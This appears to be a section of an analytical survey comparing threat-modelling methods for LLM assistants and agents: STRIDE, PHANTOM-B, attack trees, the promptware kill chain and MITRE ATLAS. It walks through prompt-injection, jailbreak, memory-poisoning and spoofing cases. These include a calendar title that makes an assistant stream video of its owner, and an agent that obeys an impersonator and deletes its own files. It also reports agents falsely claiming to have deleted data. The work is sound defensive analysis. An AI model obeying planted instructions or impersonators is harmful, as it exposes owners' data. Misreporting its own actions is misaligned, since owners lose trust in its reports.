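The diagram can affect the results even more than the scoring. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi analysed an assistant that answers medical questions using patients' records. Their diagram has five outside parties, seven processes, four data stores, 33 flows and eight trust boundaries. By the chart above, that makes 5 × 2 + 7 × 6 + 4 × 3 + 33 × 3 = 163 combinations, and they had room to publish the results for only one element of each type. They drew the language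 model as a process, so all six STRIDE categories applied to it. If they had drawn it as a data store, spoofing and elevation of privilege would have dropped out. If the hospital had rented the model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an outside party, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. An engineer who follows the chart would therefore look for tampering inside the model when it is drawn as a process but not when it is drawn as an outside party, even if it is equally easy to manipulate in both cases.

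Nagaraja and Bahsi found prompt injection in two places, the flow from the user to the web application and the model itself. This duplication is useful because it suggests two defences, which different teams usually handle. Security staff can filter what users type, and data scientists can train the model to reject improper requests. But they took most of their threats from ATLAS, OWASP's list and conventional security, and used STRIDE mainly to place them on the diagram, so their analysis can't show whether STRIDE alone would have led them to prompt injection. They also excluded over-reliance by assuming that the model's answers were trustworthy, which is a large assumption for medical advice.

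Tete (2024), in *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications*, studied an assistant for doctors and listed one general threat for each letter of STRIDE, such as fake credentials for spoofing and too many requests for denial of service. Later researchers criticise this analysis for not connecting threats to components. Tete rated each threat on only the first three DREAD criteria (damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability). Denial of service scored high on all three. Prompt injection, listed under tampering, scored high for damage and exploitability and medium for reproducibility. Jailbreaks appear in Tete's survey of attacks but not under any of the STRIDE letters. Most of the listed threats could apply to any website, which shows how little STRIDE adds if the engineer doesn't go through the system diagram.

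### Tampering or elevation of privilege?

Analysts disagree about which STRIDE category a jailbreak belongs to. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 507 types of attack. It classifies a jailbreak as tampering if it succeeds through harmful output, and as elevation of privilege if it needs the model to take an action, such as sending mail. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) classifies both kinds as elevation of privilege, on the grounds that getting past a model's safety training is like gaining extra rights.

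| Source | Jailbreak | Hidden instructions in content the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Tete | No letter | Tampering |
| Nagaraja and Bahsi | Tampering | Tampering |
| Moia and colleagues | Part of a risk with several letters | Three or four letters, depending on the system |
| Iyer and colleagues | Tampering | Elevation of privilege if the model acts on them |
| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | Elevation of privilege | Elevation of privilege |

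ATLAS, which uses tactics instead of letters, is similarly ambiguous. The version that Jedrzejewski and colleagues examined listed jailbreaks under both defence evasion and privilege escalation.

Neither tampering nor elevation of privilege fits a jailbreak well. Tampering normally means changing something without permission, but a chatbot's users are allowed to type what they like. Elevation of privilege normally means getting past a permission check, but a jailbreak doesn't change the rights of the user's account.

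Classifying a hostile message as tampering or as elevation of privilege affects what an engineer does next. The usual defences against tampering are integrity checks and input filters, but a hostile message to the email assistant can pass an integrity check because nobody altered it. Under elevation of privilege, the engineer would limit what the program can do, for instance by requiring the owner's approval before the send-mail tool writes to a new address. That works even if the model follows the hostile instruction. It does much less against a jailbreak where the text itself is the harm, so the distinction Iyer and colleagues draw between output and action is sensible.

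How jailbreaks are classified also affects any test of whether a threat model foresaw them. A team that had written "tampering with the prompt" in 2021 would count as having foreseen jailbreaks under Nagaraja and Bahsi's classification, but not under Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's.

### False identities and missing records

Iyer and colleagues leave out spoofing and repudiation because they hold that neither applies to inference-time attacks. They use this term for attacks made through the model's input while it is in use, without access to its training or parameters.

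One of the tests in *Agents of Chaos* contradicts this for spoofing. A researcher changed their display name on the chat server to that of the agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the user's permanent ID hadn't changed and refused to comply. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There the agent, which had no record of the earlier conversation, accepted the name and followed orders to delete its memory and configuration files and give the researcher administrative access. The attack came entirely through the agent's ordinary input and depended on a false identity.

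Iyer and colleagues could still classify it, with control of the agent as the target and deception as a technique. But the label "spoofing" leads an engineer to a remedy that "elevation of privilege" might not. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions so that it can check the ID in every channel, though this gets harder when the agent works across several services. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, keeps the spoofing category for the same kind of weakness, where a privileged action depends on who is calling.

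The case for repudiation is weaker. That audit excludes it from its scope as a matter of logging, separate from the coding errors it covers. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe an attack that does occur in use, in which someone submits a malicious query to the medical assistant, then alters the logs and denies having sent it. The attack needs access to the logs as well as the model's input, so Iyer and colleagues can reasonably exclude it from a list of attacks on models, but an engineer responsible for the whole application still has to consider it.

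Agents make records less reliable even without such an attacker. The email that the agent wrongly reported deleting is one example. In another, an agent assured a researcher that it had erased the researcher's name, but the name remained in the current conversation. These false reports aren't strictly repudiation, because the agent claimed an action instead of denying one. The remedy is still for the program to record each action and its result, so that the owner doesn't have to rely on the model's account.

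### New versions of the letters

Several authors have adapted STRIDE for AI. In STRIDE-AI, which shares its name with an older method for machine learning, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz turn spoofing into impersonation of a model, tampering into poisoning of data or models, and repudiation into loss of the record of where an output came from. Information disclosure becomes recovery of training data, denial of service becomes exhaustion of computing resources, and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing safety training. The new headings are easier to apply, but narrower. An engineer who reads tampering only as poisoning could overlook a changed recipient in the send-mail tool.

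Two researchers tested STRIDE-AI on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They identified indirect prompt injection as a likely threat, then tried 50 attacks, three times each, and 80% succeeded. After they stripped formatting code from retrieved documents and marked emails as quoted material, the rate fell to 15%. They conclude that STRIDE-AI correctly predicted the risk. But indirect prompt injection had already been described in 2023, in work that they cite, and they included the attack in their own test set. The fall in the success rate measures the effect of the two defences, which an engineer could have taken from the earlier research without STRIDE-AI.

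*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six letters and adds an A for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, unsafe tool use and interference with the model's reasoning. This avoids the argument over where prompt injection belongs. However, each original letter stands for the loss of a property such as integrity, while A only indicates what kind of system is under attack, so it doesn't suggest a defence. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) takes a similar approach, using a separate framework for agents and mapping nine threats to both that framework and STRIDE.

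ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Several models that can read images look for threats in a system diagram, and another model combines their findings. Bandara and colleagues trained and tested the image models on about 1,200 examples that software had generated, including the labels that list the threats in each. Good results on these examples show that the models learned to reproduce the labels, but not that they can find threats the labels left out.

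### PHANTOM-B

Shostack prefers to leave STRIDE as it is and use a second tool, PHANTOM-B, alongside it. His July 2026 paper applies STRIDE to the whole system, and PHANTOM-B to the language model and the parts that communicate with it. For the email assistant, PHANTOM-B's eight prompts might lead to these threats.

| Prompt | Possible threat to the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A message contains instructions to forward the owner's mail |
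| Hallucination | A summary mentions a meeting that nobody arranged |
| Anthropomorphisation | The designers tell the model not to share private mail, and trust it as they would a conscientious secretary |
| Non-explainability | The assistant archives a complaint, and nobody can find out why |
| Training issues | Planted text in the training data makes the model favour one supplier |
| Over-reliance on the model | The tool sends replies that nobody has read |
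| Missing security engineering | The memory has no access control |
| Biases | The assistant marks mail from people with foreign names as less urgent |

Asking the model why it archived the complaint wouldn't help, because it would produce a plausible reason instead of an accurate account of what happened. Training issues include accidental errors in the data and deliberate poisoning, which can take as few as 250 documents according to research Shostack cites. Bias is a separate prompt because it usually arises by accident and people can disagree about the baseline for judging it.

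Shostack limits PHANTOM-B to the concerns of people who use a model, so it doesn't cover threats to those who train one. He leaves out defences because he thinks they change faster than the threats. He favours practical problems over coverage of academic research, and says the ways people built such systems in 2026 strongly influenced the list.

He also compares it with other tools, including these four. "Distinctness" means how little a tool's threats overlap with each other or with older lists.

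| Tool | Effort to learn | Effort to use | Distinctness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B | Low | Low | High | Low |
| MITRE ATLAS | High | High | Medium | High |
| OWASP's top ten for language models | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Google's Secure AI Framework | Medium | Low | High | High |

These are Shostack's own judgements, without measurements to support them, but they don't especially favour his tool, PHANTOM-B. He rates Google's framework as equal to it in two columns and more detailed, so the only advantage he claims for PHANTOM-B here is that it is easier to learn. The comparison doesn't include STRIDE.

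Some of the prompts may be too broad to produce specific threats. Shostack calls the prompt about missing security engineering a catch-all, and over-reliance could describe almost any bad outcome of using a model. His distinction between prompts and categories answers people who want a tidy classification well, but it answers this problem less well, because a prompt has to help people think of specific threats.

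Tampering is just as broad, but STRIDE's chart narrows it by attaching it to one element at a time. An engineer can narrow over-reliance in the same way by asking which of the assistant's tools act without a person's approval, which leads to the send-mail tool. Anthropomorphisation can lead an engineer to check whether a written instruction is the only thing protecting private mail. Missing security engineering doesn't narrow in this way and is mostly a reminder to do the rest of the work, including STRIDE.

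PHANTOM-B would also have helped with the agent that reset its email account. An engineer considering over-reliance could have asked whether the agent should be able to do that without its owner's approval, a question that none of STRIDE's categories would prompt. But Shostack published PHANTOM-B five months after *Agents of Chaos*, so this match is retrospective. Neither list covers the owner who sends abuse to a neighbour, unless "missing security engineering" is read so broadly that it covers everything else too.

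## Can attack trees and kill chains describe attacks carried out in natural language?

A hostile message in the email assistant's mailbox can leak the owner's mail only if the text reaches the model, the model follows its instructions, and the assistant has some way to send the mail out. An engineer can use STRIDE to find each of these weaknesses separately, while attack trees and kill chains show how an attacker might combine them.

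### The arithmetic of an attack tree

Here is a tree for this attack, with made-up probabilities.

```
Leak the owner's mail to a stranger  (AND)              0.04
|
+-- The stranger's text reaches the model               0.5
|
+-- The model obeys it                                  0.1
|
+-- An outgoing channel is open  (OR)                   0.8
      |
      +-- The send-mail tool accepts any address        0.6
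      +-- The assistant's answers can load web links    0.5
```

At an OR node, the attack fails only if every alternative fails. Both channels are closed with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so at least one is open with probability 0.8. At an AND node, the attacker needs every step, so the engineer multiplies: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04. For steps with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

- AND = p₁ × p₂ × …
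- OR = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Time follows different rules. The attacker must complete every step under an AND node, so the engineer adds up the times, but at an OR node the attacker takes the quickest option. Suppose it takes an hour to get a message to the model, twenty hours to find wording that the model obeys, and two hours to exploit the send-mail tool or five to exploit the links. The quickest attack then takes 1 + 20 + 2 = 23 hours. But the attacker can reuse the wording, so attacking a second victim with the same assistant might take only three hours.

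### Repeated attempts

The stranger can also send more than one message. If fifty attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%.

But whether a channel is open usually depends on the assistant's settings, which don't change between messages. In the 20% of cases where both channels are closed, all fifty attempts fail. In the other 80%, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and at least one of the fifty succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.92, or about 74%.

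The model could also react to the same text in the same way every time. If it does, the stranger's repeated attempts only make the text more likely to reach the model.

| What stays the same across all fifty attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% |
| Whether a channel is open | 74% |
| Whether the model obeys | 10% |
| All three steps | 4% |

The probabilities on the tree are the same in every row, so an engineer who reads only the tree can't tell which of these answers is right.

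Dependence between victims also matters, because many people use the same model. Suppose the stranger sends the same message to fifty owners. The expected number of leaks is 50 × 0.04 = 2. If the owners' assistants react independently, the actual number will probably be close to 2. If they all run the same model, and it either follows the message's instructions or doesn't, there is a 90% chance of no leaks and a 10% chance of about twenty.

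Tests on real models fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one, ten and a hundred attempts on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat has figures for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without extra safeguards. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried five malicious tasks 25 times each on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

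| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |

Repetition helps the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that the single-attempt figure averages easy and hard cases. Suppose an attack works half the time in one setting out of ten and never in the other nine. Its average success rate is 5%, and the formula predicts 40% after ten attempts, but the real figure is just under 10% because repetition doesn't help in the nine settings where the attack never works. Whenever success rates differ between cases, putting the average into the formula overstates the effect of repetition.

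### Why "the model obeys" has no stable value

An attacker whose message fails can try a different one. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace, then tested them on other tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest older one. In the tree above, that would raise a single message's chance of success from about 4% to 32%. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, chat and banking systems, so the attacker wouldn't need to know much about the victim's application.

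Attack success also depends on the setting. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but an attack got through 17.8% of the time in the graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded in a coding environment without safeguards, and 2.09% with them. In a browser without safeguards, the figure was about 31%.

New models change the figure again. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 test scenarios. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't justify entering a success rate of zero on the attack tree. If the true rate were 2.3% and the scenarios were independent, a test of that size would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. On a more general test, attacks on the same model succeeded in 2% of cases after 15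 attempts.

So a probability for this step is meaningful only if the engineer specifies the model, the setting, the attacker's skill and the number of attempts. The probability may change within a few months, even if nobody has changed the application.

Adding detail to the tree doesn't solve the problem. An engineer could replace "the model obeys" with an OR node that lists different wordings of the request. If ten independent wordings each had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 65%, and adding more would bring it closer to 100%. But people can phrase the same request in endless ways, so the result would depend on how many the engineer listed. In Schneier's tree for opening a safe, the alternatives are different physical actions, and there are far fewer of them.

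### Attack trees for a medical assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi followed their STRIDE analysis of a medical assistant with two studies based on attack trees. Both use three trees, whose goals are to interfere with medical procedures, leak patients' records and cut off access to the system. They divide each path into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step, which is the attack itself. Neither study multiplies probabilities along a path.

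*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, taking the likelihood from the path that seems most plausible. These are the four risks for the first goal.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted advice on medication | 4 | 4 | 16 |
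| Unauthorised medical procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affects another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Nagaraja and Bahsi assigned the ratings using their own judgement of how much medical or procedural knowledge an attack requires and how technically difficult it is. They leave review by doctors and security specialists to future work. They give prompt injection a 4 because anyone with access can write a prompt without medical knowledge. This shows how easy the attack is to try, but it is weak evidence of how often the model will follow the injected instructions.

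For *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), they added defences to the trees and took the scores from published vulnerabilities in other software. For each step, they looked for a comparable vulnerability and used its exploitability score from CVSS, the severity scale that Moia and colleagues also used. Where nothing matched, they adapted the nearest equivalent. The formula is:

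E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors are how close the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to help. An OR node takes the highest score among its child nodes, and an AND node takes the lowest.

For prompt injection, the tree has five preconditions under an OR node.

| Way of controlling what the model reads | Exploitability |
|---|---|
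| Take over a user's computer | 3.89 |
| Take over a user's account | 2.84 |
| Be a malicious user | 2.84 |
| Intercept the web session | 2.22 |
| Steal an access key | 2.07 |

The highest score is 3.89, the maximum the formula allows. The injection also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. Adding 3.60 for impact gives 7.5 out of 10 after rounding.

The model's behaviour has little effect on this result. In the scored tree, indirect injection comes after the same five preconditions as direct injection. But someone who plants instructions in an outside medical database doesn't need to steal an account or take over a computer, so better logins wouldn't stop that attack. The scoring rules make the problem worse by giving the injection step the complexity of most of its preconditions. If the hospital makes most of them harder, the injection's score falls from 3.89 to 2.22, even though the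 model is just as likely to follow the planted instructions.

Taking the lowest score also hides the benefit of a second layer of defence. Hardening all five preconditions reduces the path's score to 1.62, and also requiring a person to approve important actions does not lower it further, because the preconditions already have the lowest score. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as an advantage because it discourages a hospital from paying twice for the same reduction. If the scores were multiplied instead, adding approval would lower the calculated risk further, as long as the reviewer sometimes caught attacks that got past the other defences.

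The rule's one mathematical advantage is that the minimum at an AND node is a safe upper limit, whether or not the steps are independent, because several events can't all happen more often than the least likely of them. The maximum at an OR node is only a lower limit, so a tree with both kinds of node produces a ranking rather than a probability. Many of the medical paths still score close to 7.5, which Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute to their choice of serious attacks that someone can carry out over a network. They recommend looking at how much a defence changes the score and where on the tree it acts.

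### What a tree shows without reliable probabilities

An attack tree can help even when nobody knows how often the model will follow an attacker's instructions. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) draws one for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In its hypothetical scenario, a developer runs a booking service and lets the agent answer customers' emails. A malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment to get other customers' records. The attack needs both control of the model and a way to send the records out, and the agent has several.

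In their analysis, running the agent's commands in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no network access left the risk at 9, in the highest category, because the agent could still send email or put the records in a link that the developer's chat program loads automatically. The risk fell to 3, or moderate, only when they also restricted who could receive email and removed suspicious links from the agent's messages. Control of the model stayed at "high" throughout, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

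These ratings also come from expert judgement, but the finding about the sandbox depends very little on them. If the developer closes one of three open channels, the attacker can use another, whether the model follows one message in ten or one in a thousand.

The analyst can still overlook an attack, but Van hamme and colleagues point out that the tree makes it easy to see which goals a new technique affects. Software can also draw the paths in place of the analyst. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends a program that works out attack routes from facts and rules about a system, though someone still has to write the rules for how attacks on language models work.

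### The promptware kill chain

An attack tree sets out an attacker's alternatives, while a kill chain follows a single attack from stage to stage. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a kill chain for "promptware", its term for prompts that behave like malicious software. Its four authors include Schneier, who wrote *Attack Trees* in 1999. They applied the chain to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, many of them demonstrations by researchers. The last column shows how many cases in their incident table include each stage.

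| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text gets the model to find out what data and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text remains in memory, or in a document that the application may read again | 17 |
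| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to another agent, program or person | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, spies on someone or causes other harm | 36 |

The paper gives conflicting totals for attacks with four or more stages. The total is at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction. The incident table lists 22, of which 15 are from 2025 and January 2026.

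| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 58% |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 71% |

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have steadily become longer, but most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and 2023 has only three cases. The average number of stages then rose only from 3.75 to 3.95. If two more of the 2024 attacks had reached four stages, 75% of that year's attacks would have done so, a higher share than in the later period.

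The sample also consists of prominent cases, and researchers may be more likely to publish an elaborate attack than another simple one. The trend does fit changes in the products, since a chatbot without memory or tools gives an attacker few ways to persist or spread. But the figures can't show how often criminals use long chains.

### One attack through the stages

In August 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack on Google Assistant, which was already in public use. Brodt and colleagues describe the attack in detail. It reached five of the seven stages of the kill chain.

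| Stage | The calendar attack |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker shares a calendar event with instructions in its title, and the assistant reads it when the owner asks about upcoming meetings |
| Privilege escalation | The title persuades the assistant to take on a role outside its normal task |
| Reconnaissance | None |
| Persistence | The event stays in the calendar, where the assistant may read it again |
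| Command and control | None |
| Lateral movement | The assistant opens Zoom, a video-calling app, on the owner's device |
| Actions on objective | The app streams video of the owner |

An engineer who calls this only "prompt injection" might concentrate on filtering calendar titles, but the later stages suggest other defences. For example, if the assistant had to ask before opening another app, the owner could prevent the spying even after the model had followed the instructions in the title. In a Lawfare article also called *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) recommend assuming that hostile text will get in and trying to stop the attack later.

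The chain can also show where defences are lacking. Brodt and colleagues reviewed existing defences and found many against prompt injection and jailbreaks, but only three against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance.

Breaking the chain may be harder than in an ordinary network, where an intruder might take days to move between stages and defenders have time to notice. A single message to a language model can contain instructions for several stages. In the OpenClaw example, the agent could read the email, look up the records and send them out while handling one request. A person who checks the logs afterwards would be too late, so the program has to block a forbidden action when the model requests it.

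### Why reconnaissance comes after entry

In Lockheed Martin's 2011 kill chain, intruders begin with reconnaissance, studying a target before choosing how to get in. Brodt and colleagues move reconnaissance to third place because the model may do this work for the attacker after the hostile text arrives. Someone who plants instructions on a public web page may not know which assistants will read them, but the instructions can direct the model to find out what files, tools and memory it has and choose its next step accordingly.

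This differs from most conventional intrusions, but only one of the 36 cases, a research demonstration from August 2024, includes it. Brodt and colleagues explain that attackers often plan all the steps in advance for a particular application, which makes this stage unnecessary. To plan this way, they have to learn how the application works before they write the prompt. That is also reconnaissance, and it happens before entry, as in the older model. The promptware chain has no stage for it, so a company that relied on the chain might overlook how much an attacker can learn from its public documentation or a trial account.

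### Did the authors fit the stages to known attacks?

All 36 cases predate the paper, so they can only show how well the chain fits attacks that had already happened. Brodt and colleagues also say that stages can be skipped, merged or carried out at the same time, and they describe the chain as a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy. This flexibility is reasonable for a planning aid, but it makes the chain hard to contradict, because almost any successful attack has an entry and a harmful result, and a two-stage attack fits as well as a five-stage one.

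The boundaries between stages are also open to interpretation. Nine of the 17 cases of persistence involve text that stays in an email, document or similar source until the application retrieves it again. An ordinary hostile email meets this definition if nobody deletes it. Requiring the attacker to change the assistant's memory or something else that lasts would exclude these nine cases and reduce the number of attacks with four or more stages from 22 to 17. Privilege escalation is similarly loose. For two attacks on Microsoft's Copilot and one on Google's Gemini, the privilege escalation column lists something the application does automatically, such as retrieving a document, rather than a jailbreak.

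Brodt and colleagues define command and control narrowly, however. Some attackers used a prompt to install conventional malware, which then received commands over the internet. Brodt and colleagues don't count these cases because the control no longer runs through the model. A broader definition would have produced more than two cases.

The nearly empty stages are also evidence against the objection. If the chain had been built only from the 36 cases, there would have been little reason to include reconnaissance, which occurs once, or command and control, which occurs twice. These stages come from earlier work on conventional intrusions, and they suggest attacks that an engineer could prepare for before they become common. For example, a team whose assistant can both save memories and read web pages could ask whether a stranger might combine these features to control it remotely.

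Two later papers use the chain more cautiously. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) treats it as an optional view, in which one stage can correspond to several parts of an attack, and advises against forcing every attack into a sequence. *SoK* (2026) classifies prompt injections mainly by how attackers write them. Its categories can cover jailbreaks and methods of disguise, but not reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, or lateral movement. An attacker could use the same wording to steal a file through one assistant and achieve nothing with another that has no access to files, so a list of wordings can't replace a description of what happens after the injection.

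To test whether the February 2026 stages anticipate the steps in new attacks, researchers could settle the definition of persistence and then apply the stages to later incidents. Initial access and actions on objective should not count as successful predictions, because nearly every attack has both. Researchers would learn more from whether reconnaissance and command-and-control become more common, and whether new attacks include an important step that none of the seven stages would have led an engineer to consider.

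## Do MITRE ATLAS entries come before or after the attacks?

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is easier to test than the promptware kill chain because each entry has a date that anyone can compare with when attackers first used the technique.

### Growth since 2020

MITRE and Microsoft created ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE relaunched it under its present name in June 2021. Language models weren't the main concern then. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes an early case in which Microsoft's red team attacked one of the company's own models that allocated cloud computing resources. The team queried the model enough to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy got wrong, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have denied.

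ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK, which supplies 14 of ATLAS's 16 tactics. The other two are AI model access, which covers ways of reaching a model, and AI attack staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the model. Microsoft's red team used both of these tactics.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
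| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | About 101 | About 69 | 57 |

The launch figures come from MITRE's release notes (2021), the 2025 figures from its later notes, and the 2026 figures from CyberDefenders. MITRE added 65 techniques and sub-techniques in the four years after the launch, then nearly 60 in eight months. Many of the recent ones concern agents. The July 2026 data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), still has 16 tactics.

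### How an entry gets in

People outside MITRE propose many of the entries. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new ways to submit techniques, defences and case studies through the ATLAS website. Sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, took part in a MITRE project that helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now publishes a new version of ATLAS every month.

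ATLAS can list a technique before any criminal has used it. According to CyberDefenders, either published research or a documented incident supports each technique. Some entries follow from a single event. Inside Cybersecurity reports that three case studies from 2023 led to additions. In one, a malicious website that ChatGPT read through a plugin could take over the conversation and steal its history. Another showed that someone could alter a language model to give out false facts.

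Other entries come from another organisation's list. In 2025, MITRE adapted 14 techniques from a matrix of attacks on AI agents made by Zenity, a company that sells security for such agents. Zenity also contributed to the first update of 2026. One technique in that update, "AI Agent Clickbait", covers web pages designed to get an agent to click, download or run something. Zenity illustrates it with a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's website. Another, "AI Service API", came from a real attack called SesameOp, in which malware received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, so the traffic looked like ordinary use of an AI service.

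A company that sells protection for agents has a commercial reason to propose attacks on agents. The attacks may be real, but ATLAS is likely to grow fastest in areas where companies have products to sell.

### Attacks seen only in research

Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique a maturity label, which indicates how strong the evidence for it is. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

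ATLAS routinely includes techniques known only from research, while ATT&CK includes them only as exceptions. The label on each ATLAS technique shows how much evidence there is for it. A bank concerned with current attacks can filter the matrix for realized techniques, while a team designing a new product can look at the others too.

The July 2026 file lists techniques roughly in order of age. These are the labels of the first 52 techniques and sub-techniques, a little under a third of the total.

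| Label | Entries dated May 2021 | Later entries | All 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Demonstrated | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Realized | 16 | 8 | 24 |

Prompt injection, jailbreaks and most attacks on agents have higher ID numbers, so the proportions may differ for them. But attackers have had five years to use the techniques in the older entries, and 20 of the 36 from May 2021 still have no recorded malicious use. Treated as predictions of malicious use, those 36 entries have a precision of 16/36, or 44%.

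That figure probably understates how good the 2021 list was, because many of the 20 are preparations that victims can't see. For example, MITRE labels searching a company's technical blogs as merely feasible, although any attacker with a web browser can do it. The same label is more informative for an attack on the hardware supply chain, since a company that found tampered chips would have some reason to report them.

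A "realized" label also doesn't show that MITRE listed the technique before attackers used it, because the label doesn't include the date of the first incident.

Labels can also be out of date. In May 2026, PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, still listed the poisoning of an agent's context as "demonstrated". This technique includes planting false notes in an agent's memory, and Microsoft had confirmed real cases of that in February, according to a wiki page called *MITRE ATLAS*. A company that filtered for realized techniques that spring would have missed context poisoning.

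### Eight techniques and their dates

The next table compares the ATLAS dates of eight techniques with the dates of their first public demonstration and first known malicious use. "Tool invocation" means getting a model to call its tools on the attacker's behalf.

| Technique | First public demonstration | ATLAS entry | First known malicious use | Entry compared with demonstration | Entry compared with malicious use |
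|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Before 2016 | May 2021 | 2016 | Over 5 years later | 5 years later |
| Compromised AI software | Known from other software | May 2021 | December 2022 | – | 19 months earlier |
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | October 2023 | Hard to date | 13 months later | – |
| Jailbreak | December 2022 | October 2023 | Hard to date | 10 months later | – |
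| Tool invocation | May 2023 | October 2023 | Hard to date | 5 months later | – |
| Memory poisoning | May 2024 | September 2025 | February 2026 | 16 months later | 5 months earlier |
| Poisoned agent tool | April 2025 | January 2026 | September 2025 | 9 months later | 4 months later |
| AI service used to control malware | None before the attack | Early 2026 | July 2025 | – | About 6 months later |

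The 2016 case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users sent it abusive messages, and CyberDefenders notes that Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. The December 2022 case is an attack on PyTorch, a widely used software library for building AI models. Someone got malicious code into its early test versions through one of the packages it relied on.

Three malicious uses are hard to date because the evidence doesn't identify the first instance of each. People were sharing jailbreaks within days of ChatGPT's release, and an observer can't usually tell whether someone wanted harmful help or only wanted to see if the jailbreak worked. PromptRiskDB shows prompt injection as "realized" by May 2026, when it was certainly common, but attackers may have used it years earlier. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that the security firm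 Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed.

For attacks on language models and agents whose first demonstration has a known date, ATLAS added an entry 5 to 16 months after that demonstration, with a median of 10. An engineer who relied on ATLAS alone would have learned about these attacks months later than people who followed the research.

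The release schedule only partly explains the delay. MITRE published four updates, in October 2022 and in January, February and April 2023, between the first demonstration of prompt injection and the update that added it. It published another four between the first demonstration of memory poisoning and its entry. Monthly releases should shorten the wait between acceptance and publication, but somebody still has to propose the technique and MITRE still has to accept it.

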